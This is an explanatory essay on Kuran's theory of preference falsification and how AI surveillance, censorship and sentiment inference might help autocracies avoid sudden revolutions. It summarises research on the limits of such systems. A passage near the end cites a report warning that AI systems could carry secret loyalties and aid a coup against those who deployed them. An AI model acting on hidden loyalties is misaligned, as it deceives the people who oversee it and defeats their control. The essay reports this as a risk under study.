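# Preference falsification, AI surveillance and the stability of autocracies

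## How does hiding one's views make revolutions sudden?

Preference falsification is expressing a view that differs from one's real view because of social or political pressure. Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, coined the term in 1987 and described the consequences at length in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The best known consequence is that revolutions can be sudden. If most people who dislike a government pretend to support it, the government looks secure to everyone, including its enemies, and it can fall within weeks once a few people stop pretending. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the theory because a regime that could use machines to estimate hidden views might be able to prevent such a collapse.

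Kuran defines a person's private preference as the political position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference as the position she expresses in front of others. She falsifies her preference when pressure makes the two differ. Falsification goes further than keeping quiet. A citizen who joins in denouncing a dissident she secretly admires is expressing a view she doesn't hold, and her neighbours draw conclusions from it.

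### Ten people and their thresholds

Kuran's simplest illustration, from *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, is a society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, which is the percentage of the ten who must openly oppose the regime before that person will too. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the regime whatever anyone else does, but the next two would join only at 20%, so open opposition stays at 10%.

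Now suppose that the second person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, for some reason of her own. Opposition is already at 10%, so she joins and raises it to 20%. The third person then joins, raising it to 30% and bringing in the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten openly oppose the government. The last person stays with the government because her threshold is 100%. Kuran calls such a chain reaction a bandwagon.

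If the third person's threshold in the original list were 30 instead of 20, the second person would still join when her threshold fell to 10, bringing opposition to 20%. Opposition would then stop growing, because the next person needs 30%. Before the shock, the two societies would look identical from the outside, with one dissenter and nine apparent loyalists in each. Even an observer who could measure the average threshold would learn little, since the averages were 47 and 48.

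Kuran took the idea of a threshold from the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling. The idea is not specific to politics, and Macy and Evtushenko list studies that apply related models to booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings. Kuran added an explanation of where political thresholds come from and why nobody can see them.

### The model of 1989

Any such explanation has to deal with an old puzzle in the economics of revolution, whose history Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) review in *Revolutions and rational choice*. Everyone who dislikes a regime gains from its fall, whether or not they helped bring it down, but those who help risk prison or death. A self-interested person should therefore stay at home. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, accepts that one person has almost no influence on the outcome. In his model, a person knows this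 and ignores the outcome when deciding what to do, weighing instead how others will treat her against the discomfort of lying.

Two parties compete in the model. The government stands for a social order labelled 0 and the opposition for one labelled 1. Each person's private preference, x, lies somewhere between them, but in public she has to pick a side. If S is the share of people she expects to back the opposition, she compares two sums:

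- for backing the government, f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- for backing the opposition, F(S) + N(x)

The terms f and F are the social rewards of belonging to each side, such as companionship and a sense of importance, and they grow with the size of the camp. N is the value of integrity, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. As S rises, the first sum shrinks and the second grows, until she switches. People who privately detest the government switch early, while those who like it switch late or never. This is how Kuran explains the Iranians who stood by the Shah at great risk even after his fall. An earlier model by the economist Gordon Tullock had no term for integrity, so people in it change sides as soon as the rewards favour it, whatever they privately think.

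Kuran also weights people by influence. A lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but well-placed minority can carry out a revolution.

A society is in equilibrium when the opposition people expect matches the opposition that appears. If everyone in Kuran's initial society expects 70% to side with the opposition, everyone with a private preference above 0.5 would join. But only 20% of people have such preferences, so fewer join than expected, people lower their expectations, and opposition falls back to zero. Kuran then has private opinion move against the government first. Next, the social rewards also shift in the opposition's favor, for instance because foreign money lets it do more for its supporters.

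| State of the society | Open opposition | Expected opposition needed to start a bandwagon | Where the bandwagon ends | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | no amount is enough | no bandwagon | 0 |
| Private opinion has turned | 0 | more than 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Social rewards have shifted as well | 0 | more than 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last column is Kuran's measure of how explosive a society is. He takes the size of the revolution that could happen, subtracts the jump in expected opposition needed to start it, and divides by the largest change possible. That gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the second row and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the third. The measure is fairly crude, because a society that needs a jump of 0.3 to move to 0.6 would also score 0.3, though it is easier to tip than the one in the second row. The column of zeros matters more for the theory. Open opposition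 is nil in all three societies, so anyone who judges by what people say in public will rate them equally calm.

A jump in expectations can set off a revolution, but only in a society that is ready for it. In the first row of the table, no rumour, however wild, would start one. Kuran gives leaders a large role because they can change expectations. Ayatollah Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that almost everyone opposed him, and told his own followers to win over the soldiers rather than fight them.

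Kuran's threshold function is a curve that gives, for each level of expected opposition, the private preference at which people switch sides. A change in social rewards moves this curve, which can prepare a revolution or, if the shift is large enough to make zero opposition unsustainable, start one. Kuran thinks this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to pre-empt American pressure over human rights. These popular measures made opposition less risky. Closer surveillance would move the curve in the opposite direction.

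Private discontent can make a revolution possible, but it can't start one by itself. In one version of the model, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change and still nobody acts. Kuran quotes a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He also cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

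### How surprised were people?

Iran is the best documented of Kuran's cases. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the agency considered them minor disturbances that the police could handle. The Soviet Union kept supporting the Shah until his last few weeks in power. Khomeini predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the uprising. As late as that December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

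Kuran reports that Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see the great explosion. Courtois and colleagues quote the lecture, given in Zurich that January, and Lenin's actual words were much weaker. He said that his generation "may not live to see the decisive battles" and that he hoped the young would fight and win them. People in Russia at the time provide better evidence that the revolution was unexpected. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled home that there had been some disorders but "nothing serious", and the Tsarina dismissed the general strike as the work of hooligans who would have stayed at home in colder weather.

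*Now out of Never* reports that a large majority of ordinary East Germans surveyed a few months after the Berlin Wall opened said that the revolution had surprised them. The Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, ran the survey between 17 February and 15 March 1990 and added the question at Kuran's request. The survey should, if anything, have understated the surprise, because the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had shown in experiments that people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw them.

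I would take all this as good evidence that these revolutions were surprises and weaker evidence for the reason.

Kuran chose his cases because they were unanticipated revolutions, so they cannot show how common such surprises are. Hidden opinion also explains only part of what happened in Petrograd. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were away at the front, and the raw recruits who replaced them disintegrated as a force when they met the crowd. Food queues, a factory lockout and a Women's Day march had filled the streets on the same day.

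### What silence does to private belief

Kuran's book adds that hiding private preferences for a long time can also change them. To pass as a supporter of the regime, a person needs supporting arguments as well as the right slogans, so she repeats claims she knows to be false and leaves out facts she knows to be true. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification. Each person who does it makes public discussion a little less informative, and everyone depends on public discussion for most of their beliefs because nobody can work out every question alone.

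The effect builds up over generations. Parents who disliked an institution but never dared to criticise it pass on only what they felt safe to say. Their children may grow up without hearing the objections or knowing much about alternatives, and so come to support the institution sincerely. Kuran expects this to go furthest in closed societies where no dissenter keeps the criticism alive, and least on matters that people know from their own lives, such as whether the shops have empty shelves.

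Preference falsification therefore has opposite effects on a regime's security over time. In the short run it hides discontent and lets revolutionary potential build up unseen, but in the long run it can wear the discontent away. An outside observer would have trouble telling whether the discontent was hidden or gone.

### The prediction of more surprises

*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) uses the theory to make a forecast: "The ubiquity of preference falsification makes more revolutionary surprises inevitable." Kuran says the forecast would be refuted by a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including their timing, but not by a general warning that some dictatorship is rotten. His *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011) applies the same reasoning to the Arab uprisings and argues that unforeseen revolts are possible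 wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly.

The forecast holds even if rulers know they are unpopular. As Courtois and colleagues point out, Kuran allowed in 1995 that a regime can know whether people like it. But the regime cannot work out how the thresholds are distributed, and the ten-person example shows how much one threshold can matter. The trigger is also unknown. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did so and set off the Arab Spring. Bouazizi's case was caught on video, the video spread, and enough Tunisians identified with him.

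In 1989, Kuran sounded more hopeful about prediction. Pollsters at Allensbach were working on ways to measure the gap between private and public opinion, and he wrote that it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He added that announcing a high potential could start a revolution or lead the government to act in time to prevent one. *The Logic of Revolutions*, a 2019 survey of the research that Kuran wrote with a co-author, describes revolutions as "typically unforeseeable" because key determinants of the decision to protest are unobservable. That conclusion depends on those determinants remaining unobservable, and the survey also warns of growing risks to protesters as regimes learn to monitor the internet.

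### Objections

The most common objection is that the theory can explain revolutions only after they happen. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that before an uprising nobody can tell whether citizens are content or falsifying their preferences, so writers can read their own opinions into other people's silence. Testimony collected afterwards does not settle the matter, because people who served a fallen regime have good reason to claim that they secretly hated it. Kuran himself makes this point about Iran.

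Slee's objection has a partial answer, because researchers can sometimes detect private opinion in advance, and modern surveys have methods for doing so. *Now out of Never* cites a 1983 article on how people in five communist countries would have voted if they had been free to. Czechoslovakia's government ran its own opinion polls, and its bulletin reminded pollsters that the results were not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Hidden preferences can therefore be measured to some degree. The objection still holds for thresholds, which are much harder to measure because a person may not know what she would do in a crowd until she is standing near one.

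Slee also doubts that there is safety in numbers, which the model assumes by having F always rise with the size of the opposition. A government can ignore a small protest and feel forced to crush a large one. The protesters in Tiananmen Square, for example, did not become safer as their numbers grew. His objection seems right, and it limits the theory to regimes that are unable or unwilling to shoot protesters. However, F includes more than physical safety, and some people may join a big protest because it matters more, whatever the risk.

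Courtois and colleagues object that Kuran never explains who goes first. He suggested that early protesters overrate their own influence or feel a moral duty to act. They reply that if nobody knows what anyone else thinks, the first protester has no grounds for expecting followers, and if she is ready to sacrifice herself anyway, it is unclear why she waited for a triggering event. Kuran's answer to Mounk was that courage varies and some people will always speak sooner than others. That is plausible, but it restates the puzzle as much as it solves it. In an example that Courtois and colleagues take from the economist Peter Leeson, sailors planning a mutiny signed their names in a circle so that the captain could not tell who had signed first. This practical solution worked for crews of about twenty.

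The historian Stephen Kotkin explains 1989 differently. In *Uncivil Society* he argues that, outside Poland, the communist establishment brought down its own system, and he compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. Timothy Garton Ash, who had stood in the crowds of 1989, rejected this in The New York Review of Books in 2009. States can live with heavy debts for a long time, he wrote, and East Germany could have lasted for years if Mikhail Gorbachev had been willing to back repression there. In Prague an improvised opposition movement, Civic Forum, formed within days and led the protests. But Garton Ash conceded that two decades of archival work had taught historians a lot about high politics and little about what moved people onto the streets in the first days, when it was not obviously safe, which is the question Kuran's theory addresses.

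A bank run is itself a bandwagon, since each depositor hurries because others are hurrying, so Kotkin's comparison undermines romantic accounts of the opposition more than it undermines Kuran's model. The model also covers splits at the top, which Kuran treats as a fall in f, the reward for siding with the government. He cites Tullock's observation that hugely inefficient regimes such as Albania's and North Korea's tend to survive while their elites stay united. The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because if a quarrel in the politburo and a march in the street are both just movements of the curves, the model cannot show which of them brought down a particular government. The difference matters a great deal for whether an autocracy could last indefinitely, because a ruler who has made mass bandwagons impossible can still lose power in a coup by his own generals, an event that Kuran's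 definition of revolution excludes.

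## How could AI surveillance keep a hated regime in power?

In the revolutions Kuran studied, the ruler usually knew little more about private opinion than anyone else. The Shah, the CIA and Khomeini all had to judge Iran largely by what Iranians did in public. Writers who fear that AI could make autocracies permanent imagine a ruler who uses it to estimate what people privately think, and who acts on the estimates before people act on their opinions. His subjects would know as little about one another's private opinions as before.

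The 2019 survey that Kuran co-wrote warned about regimes monitoring the internet, but the argument about AI surveillance comes from other writers. They rarely describe it in terms of thresholds, so connecting it to Kuran's model requires some inference.

### Who makes the argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, imagines North Koreans wearing a bracelet that records what they say and do, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. The government might then be able to "gauge what each and every citizen is thinking", and someone who reacted angrily to a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a prison camp the next day. Harari also expects that concentrating information in one place, once a handicap for dictators, could become an advantage. The Soviet Union made bad decisions partly because nobody could process everything that reached the centre,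 whereas machine learning works better with more data.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications. From these, without needing a bracelet, it could list everyone who disagrees with the government, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do". He adds that people living under such a regime would find it very hard to overthrow, since they would have no powerful AI of their own. Like Harari, he is describing a future system, and he says such a list "might be frighteningly plausible".

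In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Rory Truex, who studies Chinese politics, recalls a similar worry about the present, that China's government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". He put this to Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two leading researchers on Chinese censorship, and neither agreed. Both said it isn't settled in advance whether a new technology will favour governments or citizens, and Truex came away more hopeful.

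The economist Bryan Caplan is often cited in this debate, but he focuses on succession. In extracts from his chapter on the totalitarian threat, which he posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. The Soviet Union and China both softened after Stalin and Mao died, so he argues that to last, a regime has to produce successors who still believe in it. It also has to expose them to the outside world or fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government that would leave no rivals.

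*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice about global problems, lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, internal resistance and failed succession. Surveillance mainly helps a regime against internal resistance. A government that stopped every protest from spreading could still lose a war or pass to a reformer like Gorbachev. The article suggests that a dictator could address the succession problem with an AI system that controls the army and the police and keeps pursuing his goals after his death, using digital error correction to stop those goals from drifting.

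Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more at 5%. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses about slightly different events, but they come from people who take the danger seriously and still think it unlikely.

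### Punishment, detention, censorship and concessions

Cameras that reliably identify protesters reduce F, the social reward for joining the opposition, because anyone who joins can expect punishment. This would undo the shift in social rewards that gave the last society in Kuran's example its high revolutionary potential. A bandwagon would start only if people expected more than 50% to join, instead of 20%, and revolutionary potential would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Nobody's private opinion would have changed, so the potential could return to 0.8 if the cameras failed or the police stopped obeying orders.

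Identification could also weaken a bandwagon that has already started. F rises with the size of the opposition partly because each protester is less likely to be identified in a larger crowd. If the police can identify 200 people a day, each person's risk of being identified is 50% in a march of 400 and 1% in a march of 20,000. If cameras identify everyone, the risk is 100% in both.

However, the police still have to act on 20,000 names. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance is not enforcement, because coercion depends on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. A regime could partly avoid this dependence with penalties that software applies automatically, such as blocking a bank card, but these probably wouldn't be enough once a crowd is outside the palace.

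Detention removes a person instead of changing her calculation. In the ten-person example, suppose the police detain the second person as soon as her threshold falls to 10%. There is then one dissenter among nine people, or 11%, and the next person needs 20%, so no one else joins. Detaining a different person can also work. If the police detain the person with a threshold of 40% instead, the bandwagon stops at four out of nine, or 44%, because the next person needs 50%. This is partly a quirk of the example, which has only one person at most thresholds. In a country where thousands of people share each threshold, the police would have to detain a large part of one of these groups to stop the bandwagon.

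A wrongful detention could also start a bandwagon. Suppose that in the same society, before anyone's threshold fell, the police wrongly detain the one true loyalist, whose threshold is 100%. If this angers the second person enough to lower her threshold to 10%, all nine remaining people end up in open opposition.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any predictive system will either cause a backlash by flagging harmless people as threats or, if it is made less sensitive, miss real opponents. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have incentives to accept many false positives to avoid missing anyone. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, note that the criteria for suspicion can be vague enough to cover entire ethnic or religious minorities.

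Censorship affects S, the share of people that each person expects to join the opposition. Where surer punishment has raised the level needed for a bandwagon to 50%, the censor only has to keep S below that. Roberts thinks that AI is currently making this easier, because most people go to a few models for answers, much as they once relied on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT, and most people there will then use DeepSeek, a domestic model that has to follow Chinese censorship rules. Those rules can be crude. When Pan was using DeepSeek to help relatives plan a trip to the Great Wall, the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and DeepSeek deleted all of it, including the information about tickets and opening times.

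Censorship probably works best before a protest begins. A person whose window overlooks a full square will revise her expectations whatever her phone shows.

Propaganda would protect a regime most thoroughly if it changed private preferences, because it would remove discontent instead of containing it. Amodei suggests that a personal AI that has learned about someone over years could in effect brainwash her. Pan is less worried about persuasion. She doubts that the effects seen in experiments will carry over to real elections, where many campaigns compete for attention. I find this less reassuring about autocracies, because they can silence competing campaigns. Pan herself also says that whoever controls a few dominant models would have a lot of influence.

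A regime could also use what it knows to make concessions early. If it can fix what people are angry about, private opinion moves back in its favour, and in Kuran's example the revolutionary potential drops from 0.3 to zero. Secrecy would help, because public reforms like the Shah's can encourage opposition. A ruler who learned privately that a city was furious about its water supply could repair the pipes without admitting that anyone had complained. Concessions work less well if people object to the ruler. A government that kept finding and fixing grievances for years would also become less hated, so part of its stability would come from governing better.

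### What the ruler knows and the public does not

Preference falsification hides a ruler's opponents from him and from each other. Sentiment inference, the use of software to estimate people's views from what they write, do, buy or search for, would reveal them only to him. A ministry might know that most of a city dislikes the government while each resident who dislikes it still thinks she is unusual.

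The ruler also needs less knowledge than his opponents do, because he can act on a secret estimate of how many people oppose him. Opponents need something closer to common knowledge, where everyone knows about the discontent and knows that everyone else knows too. A woman who has learned that her neighbours hate the government may still stay at home if she thinks they don't know this about each other, because she would expect to protest alone.

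The asymmetry could disappear if the estimates leaked. An AI system could produce much more detailed figures, perhaps for every district and barracks, than the opinion polls that Czechoslovakia's government kept secret. Leaking them could have the same effect as the public announcement of high revolutionary potential that Kuran discussed in 1989.

A leak would still have to change what people expect others to do. If a stolen file showed that 80% of the population privately opposed the government, readers might doubt that more than half would march. The government would call the file a forgery, and people used to AI fakes might believe the government or be unsure. Pan mentions a theoretical paper on political capture of the media, in which even fully rational people learn less because they can't tell which sources to trust.

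AI could help citizens more directly. Pan points out that many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and train away some of the political restrictions. Roberts suggests that AI agents could do work that once needed an organisation, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. China has suppressed most of its independent organisations over the past 15 to 20 years, so such agents could matter a great deal for holding local officials to account.

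Private use of a chatbot would do less to start a bandwagon of protest than a video that reaches everyone at once, like the one of Bouazizi. A citizen with an open-weight model may have software nearly as good as the government's, but she does not have the government's phone and payment records. Even if she somehow learned from the model what her neighbours thought, they would not know that she knew. The argument that technology can also weaken a regime therefore seems strongest for information that people receive together.

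### When hiding no longer protects anyone

In Harari's bracelet example, a North Korean goes to a camp for being angry, although she has done nothing in public. The argument below is based on Kuran's model, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose that the regime can read private preferences perfectly and imposes a penalty P on everyone whose preference x is hostile, whatever they do in public. The two sums that a person compares become:

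- for backing the government, f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) − P(x)
- for backing the opposition, F(S) + N(x) − P(x)

She faces the same penalty whether she speaks out or stays quiet, so it makes her life worse but gives her no reason to choose silence, and her threshold doesn't change.

The regime may even lose some of the deterrence it had. Say that open opposition used to bring her 10 units of punishment and silence brought none. If the regime now punishes her hidden views with 6 units and leaves the maximum at 10, speaking out adds only 4 more, so her threshold falls. The regime could restore the gap by raising the maximum to 16, but it can't do this if the maximum is already death.

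The regime can lock up the people it identifies, in which case their incentives no longer matter. It can also keep the penalties for private views mild or invisible, such as a promotion that never comes, and save the harsh ones for open dissent. If the surveillance is imperfect, people also keep some incentive to falsify their preferences. A person who can lower her risk by acting loyal more convincingly will probably do more of it.

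If AI surveillance were perfect, the only reliable protection would be to hold the approved opinion sincerely. Some people might talk themselves into believing it, and parents would have a strong reason to raise children who never doubted it. This would speed up the process Kuran describes, in which hidden discontent eventually disappears.

So a careful ruler would gain more by watching hidden opponents than by punishing all of them. Rulers or their police may not be this careful.

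### Officials and soldiers

Officials and soldiers falsify their preferences too, and they carry extra weight in Kuran's model. A ruler might gain more from knowing the real views of a few thousand officers than those of millions of farmers. This knowledge would also help him guard against coups, which Kuran's theory leaves out.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking documents or refusing to cooperate, because politicians cannot fully observe their preferences or behaviour. She writes that AI is closing this gap in oversight because it can merge and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

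*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises a related argument that the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made in Foreign Affairs. Dictators have usually had to choose between competent subordinates, who could overthrow them, and loyal mediocrities, who govern badly. AI could let them avoid this choice by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them.

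China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well. Officials differ from ordinary citizens in that the government needs them to run the surveillance.

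Replacing people with AI would avoid that problem. Amodei observes that autocracies now depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. A drone army would have no such limits and would need only a few operators. In the model, this would remove the soldiers whose defection has decided many revolutions. So far, governments have mostly made announcements about replacing people. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

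Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that replacing human agents with AI would free a dictator from depending on people. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot check their work. These engineers would decide which threats get flagged and what the ruler sees. In a crisis, they could make a deal with a challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that was supposed to protect the throne but came to sell it. Russia already treats its programmers as hard to replace. When they began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

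Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' large new data centre, and the US government has shown that it can cut off access to American models. In June 2026, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

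This objection depends on AI systems continuing to need human engineers. Gunitsky expects that they will for the foreseeable future, though he says he met a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they would soon run themselves. Even if they did, a ruler would have to trust whoever trained them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A dictator who replaced his generals with machines could therefore still face a coup and might have no way to look for the plotters.

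## Can AI find out what frightened people think?

A ruler might want to know how many people are discontented, who they are, or when they will act. Software can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. It could get the number of opponents in a city exactly right while mislabelling a fifth of the residents. That would be good enough for a minister deciding whether to lower bread prices, but much less useful to the police.

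### What repression does to the data

The best known argument that AI will struggle to find out what frightened people think comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University. He argues that the more a regime represses people, the less its AI can learn from training on what they write. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the 2025 version of the paper, renames it the "authoritarian data problem". The original name adapts an older idea, that repression can make a dictator less secure because it hides discontent from him. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces that idea to Ronald Wintrobe.

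*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on censorship. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's own model of political sensitivity. He found that the AI was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been, and that this drop was larger in political crises. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people discussed similar subjects without censorship, improved it significantly.

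A censorship model learns from posts that someone has labelled as acceptable or sensitive. If people are too frightened to write that a leader should resign, the model has few examples of how they would put it. Deleting posts probably harms the model less than this self-censorship does, because a company can keep a copy of a deleted post and train on it. When people begin to write what they had held back in a crisis, the model has little training data to help it recognise those posts.

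Foreign posts only partly fill the gap. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that Weibo users rely on puns, homophones and allusions that Chinese speakers on Western platforms may not use. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, suggests that Chinese users of Western platforms should write as plainly as possible, so that the regime can't collect more coded language for training.

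He also argues that AI can't censor ideas it has never read, but once a human censor has noticed a new joke, software can delete the copies. His own opening example suggests that new ideas don't escape censorship for long. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms spiked before officials suppressed it. One WeChat user said his joke about immortality disappeared from his phone and never reached his colleague.

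The 2023 abstract describes crises as times when people reveal their true preferences, but in Kuran's model some people join a growing opposition because it has become the safer side. Posts from a crisis would give a regime more honest training data than usual, but some of the new dissent in them would be insincere.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) had already made a related argument, partly in reply to Harari's claim that centralised information could become an advantage for dictators. They worry about officials as well as citizens. An official whose career depends on a number has a reason to falsify it, and software that processes the number can't correct it. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system, punished the doctor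 who first reported the illness, and kept saying there were no new cases.

The three political scientists also describe how a mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose the police train software on arrest records, and most of those arrests were of people from one minority. The software will send the police back to that minority, they will arrest more of its members, and the new records will appear to confirm the suspicion. Meanwhile, a discontented lieutenant from the majority may never be noticed. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can complain about it in public. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims and credited Yang with testing a similar idea against data.

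### What newer models change

Yang's experiment predates current language models, which weaken part of his argument. Older classifiers depended heavily on labelled examples, but a current model has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it from countries without censorship, and can follow written instructions about what to look for. In 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model to check. The instructions target political satire, including historical analogies about current politicians. A model trained on texts about Chinese history could catch a new analogy that a classifier trained only on last year's deletions would probably miss.

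Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, wrote that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the data problem. For censorship, that now looks too confident. But he also gave a reason to expect trouble with newer models: so much Chinese text online comes from spaces the government controls. China blocks Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition had about 1.3 million entries when he wrote. Baidu Baike, the government-backed alternative, had more than 27 million.

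Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that adding Chinese state media to a model's training data shifted its answers to political questions. The effect was much larger than that of adding general Chinese text from the internet, according to UC San Diego, where one of the senior researchers works. The researchers also ran an audit with 6,051 prompts across 37 countries (Fortune, 2026). Commercial models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than when asked in English.

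A minister who asks a chatbot how people in his province feel may get back some of his own government's propaganda that the model absorbed in training. He could reduce the problem by giving the model private messages to read, so that it relied less on its training data, but people who expect this will be careful in private messages too.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. This could help the police choose whom to watch even if the system misjudges many individual posts.

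A model that can sort people by what they post may not be able to find out what they hide. To test whether it can, a researcher would have to compare its guesses with what the same people said when they felt safe. Predicting an American's party from her posts is an easier test, because she has less reason to disguise it.

Behaviour may reveal more than words. Someone who praises the president online might also search for ways to move money abroad, and inferring views from such behaviour is closer to what Amodei imagines, an AI that detects disagreement people never express. But software can learn which habits go with discontent only from people whose real views the regime already knows. Arrest records are a poor source for the reason Farrell and colleagues give. A survey that promised anonymity but was secretly linked to phone records would be better, provided that people believed the promise.

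### Counting the discontented

Even fairly inaccurate software can count opponents well if the regime knows how often it is wrong. Suppose that 40% of a population is discontented. A classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of discontented people, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly clears 80% of contented people and wrongly flags the other 20%. It then flags 32% of the population correctly and 12% wrongly, which makes 44%. An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards:

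estimated discontent = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This gives (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40. The estimated share is correct, although the classifier mislabelled one person in five.

Now suppose that people get better at hiding their views and sensitivity falls to 50%. The classifier then flags only 32% of the population. If the regime doesn't notice the change and still uses 80% in the formula, it infers that 20% are discontented, half its earlier estimate, even though nobody has changed their mind.

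| Situation | Truly discontented | Sensitivity | Share flagged | Regime's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 80% | 44% | 40% |
| People hide better | 40% | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| People hide better and more of them are discontented | 60% | 50% | 38% | 30% |

The last row shows the most dangerous case for a ruler. A crackdown could easily anger people and make them more careful at the same time. Discontent would rise from 40% to 60% while his estimate of it fell from 40% to 30%, and he might conclude that the crackdown had worked.

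Surveillance can have this effect without a crackdown. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) used a survey experiment with 5,025 respondents in Kazakhstan and found that people express political views less when they think they are being watched. He also describes the experiment in *Surveillance Silences the Informed*. A government that boasts about its cameras may therefore get more obedience but worse data. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls such boasting a "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

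A regime can correct its estimate if it learns the new sensitivity. With 50% in the formula, the 32% in the second row again gives the correct 40%. To learn the sensitivity, the regime needs a measure of discontent that doesn't depend on the software. One option is a list experiment, a survey in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Researchers compare the average with that of a second group whose list omits the sensitive statement.

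Elections are another option. Gehlbach and colleagues use a formal model to show that partly competitive elections can ease the dictator's dilemma, because they reveal discontent in a controlled way. A regime could check its software's estimates against the results in each district, as long as local officials didn't alter the count and voters trusted that the ballot was secret.

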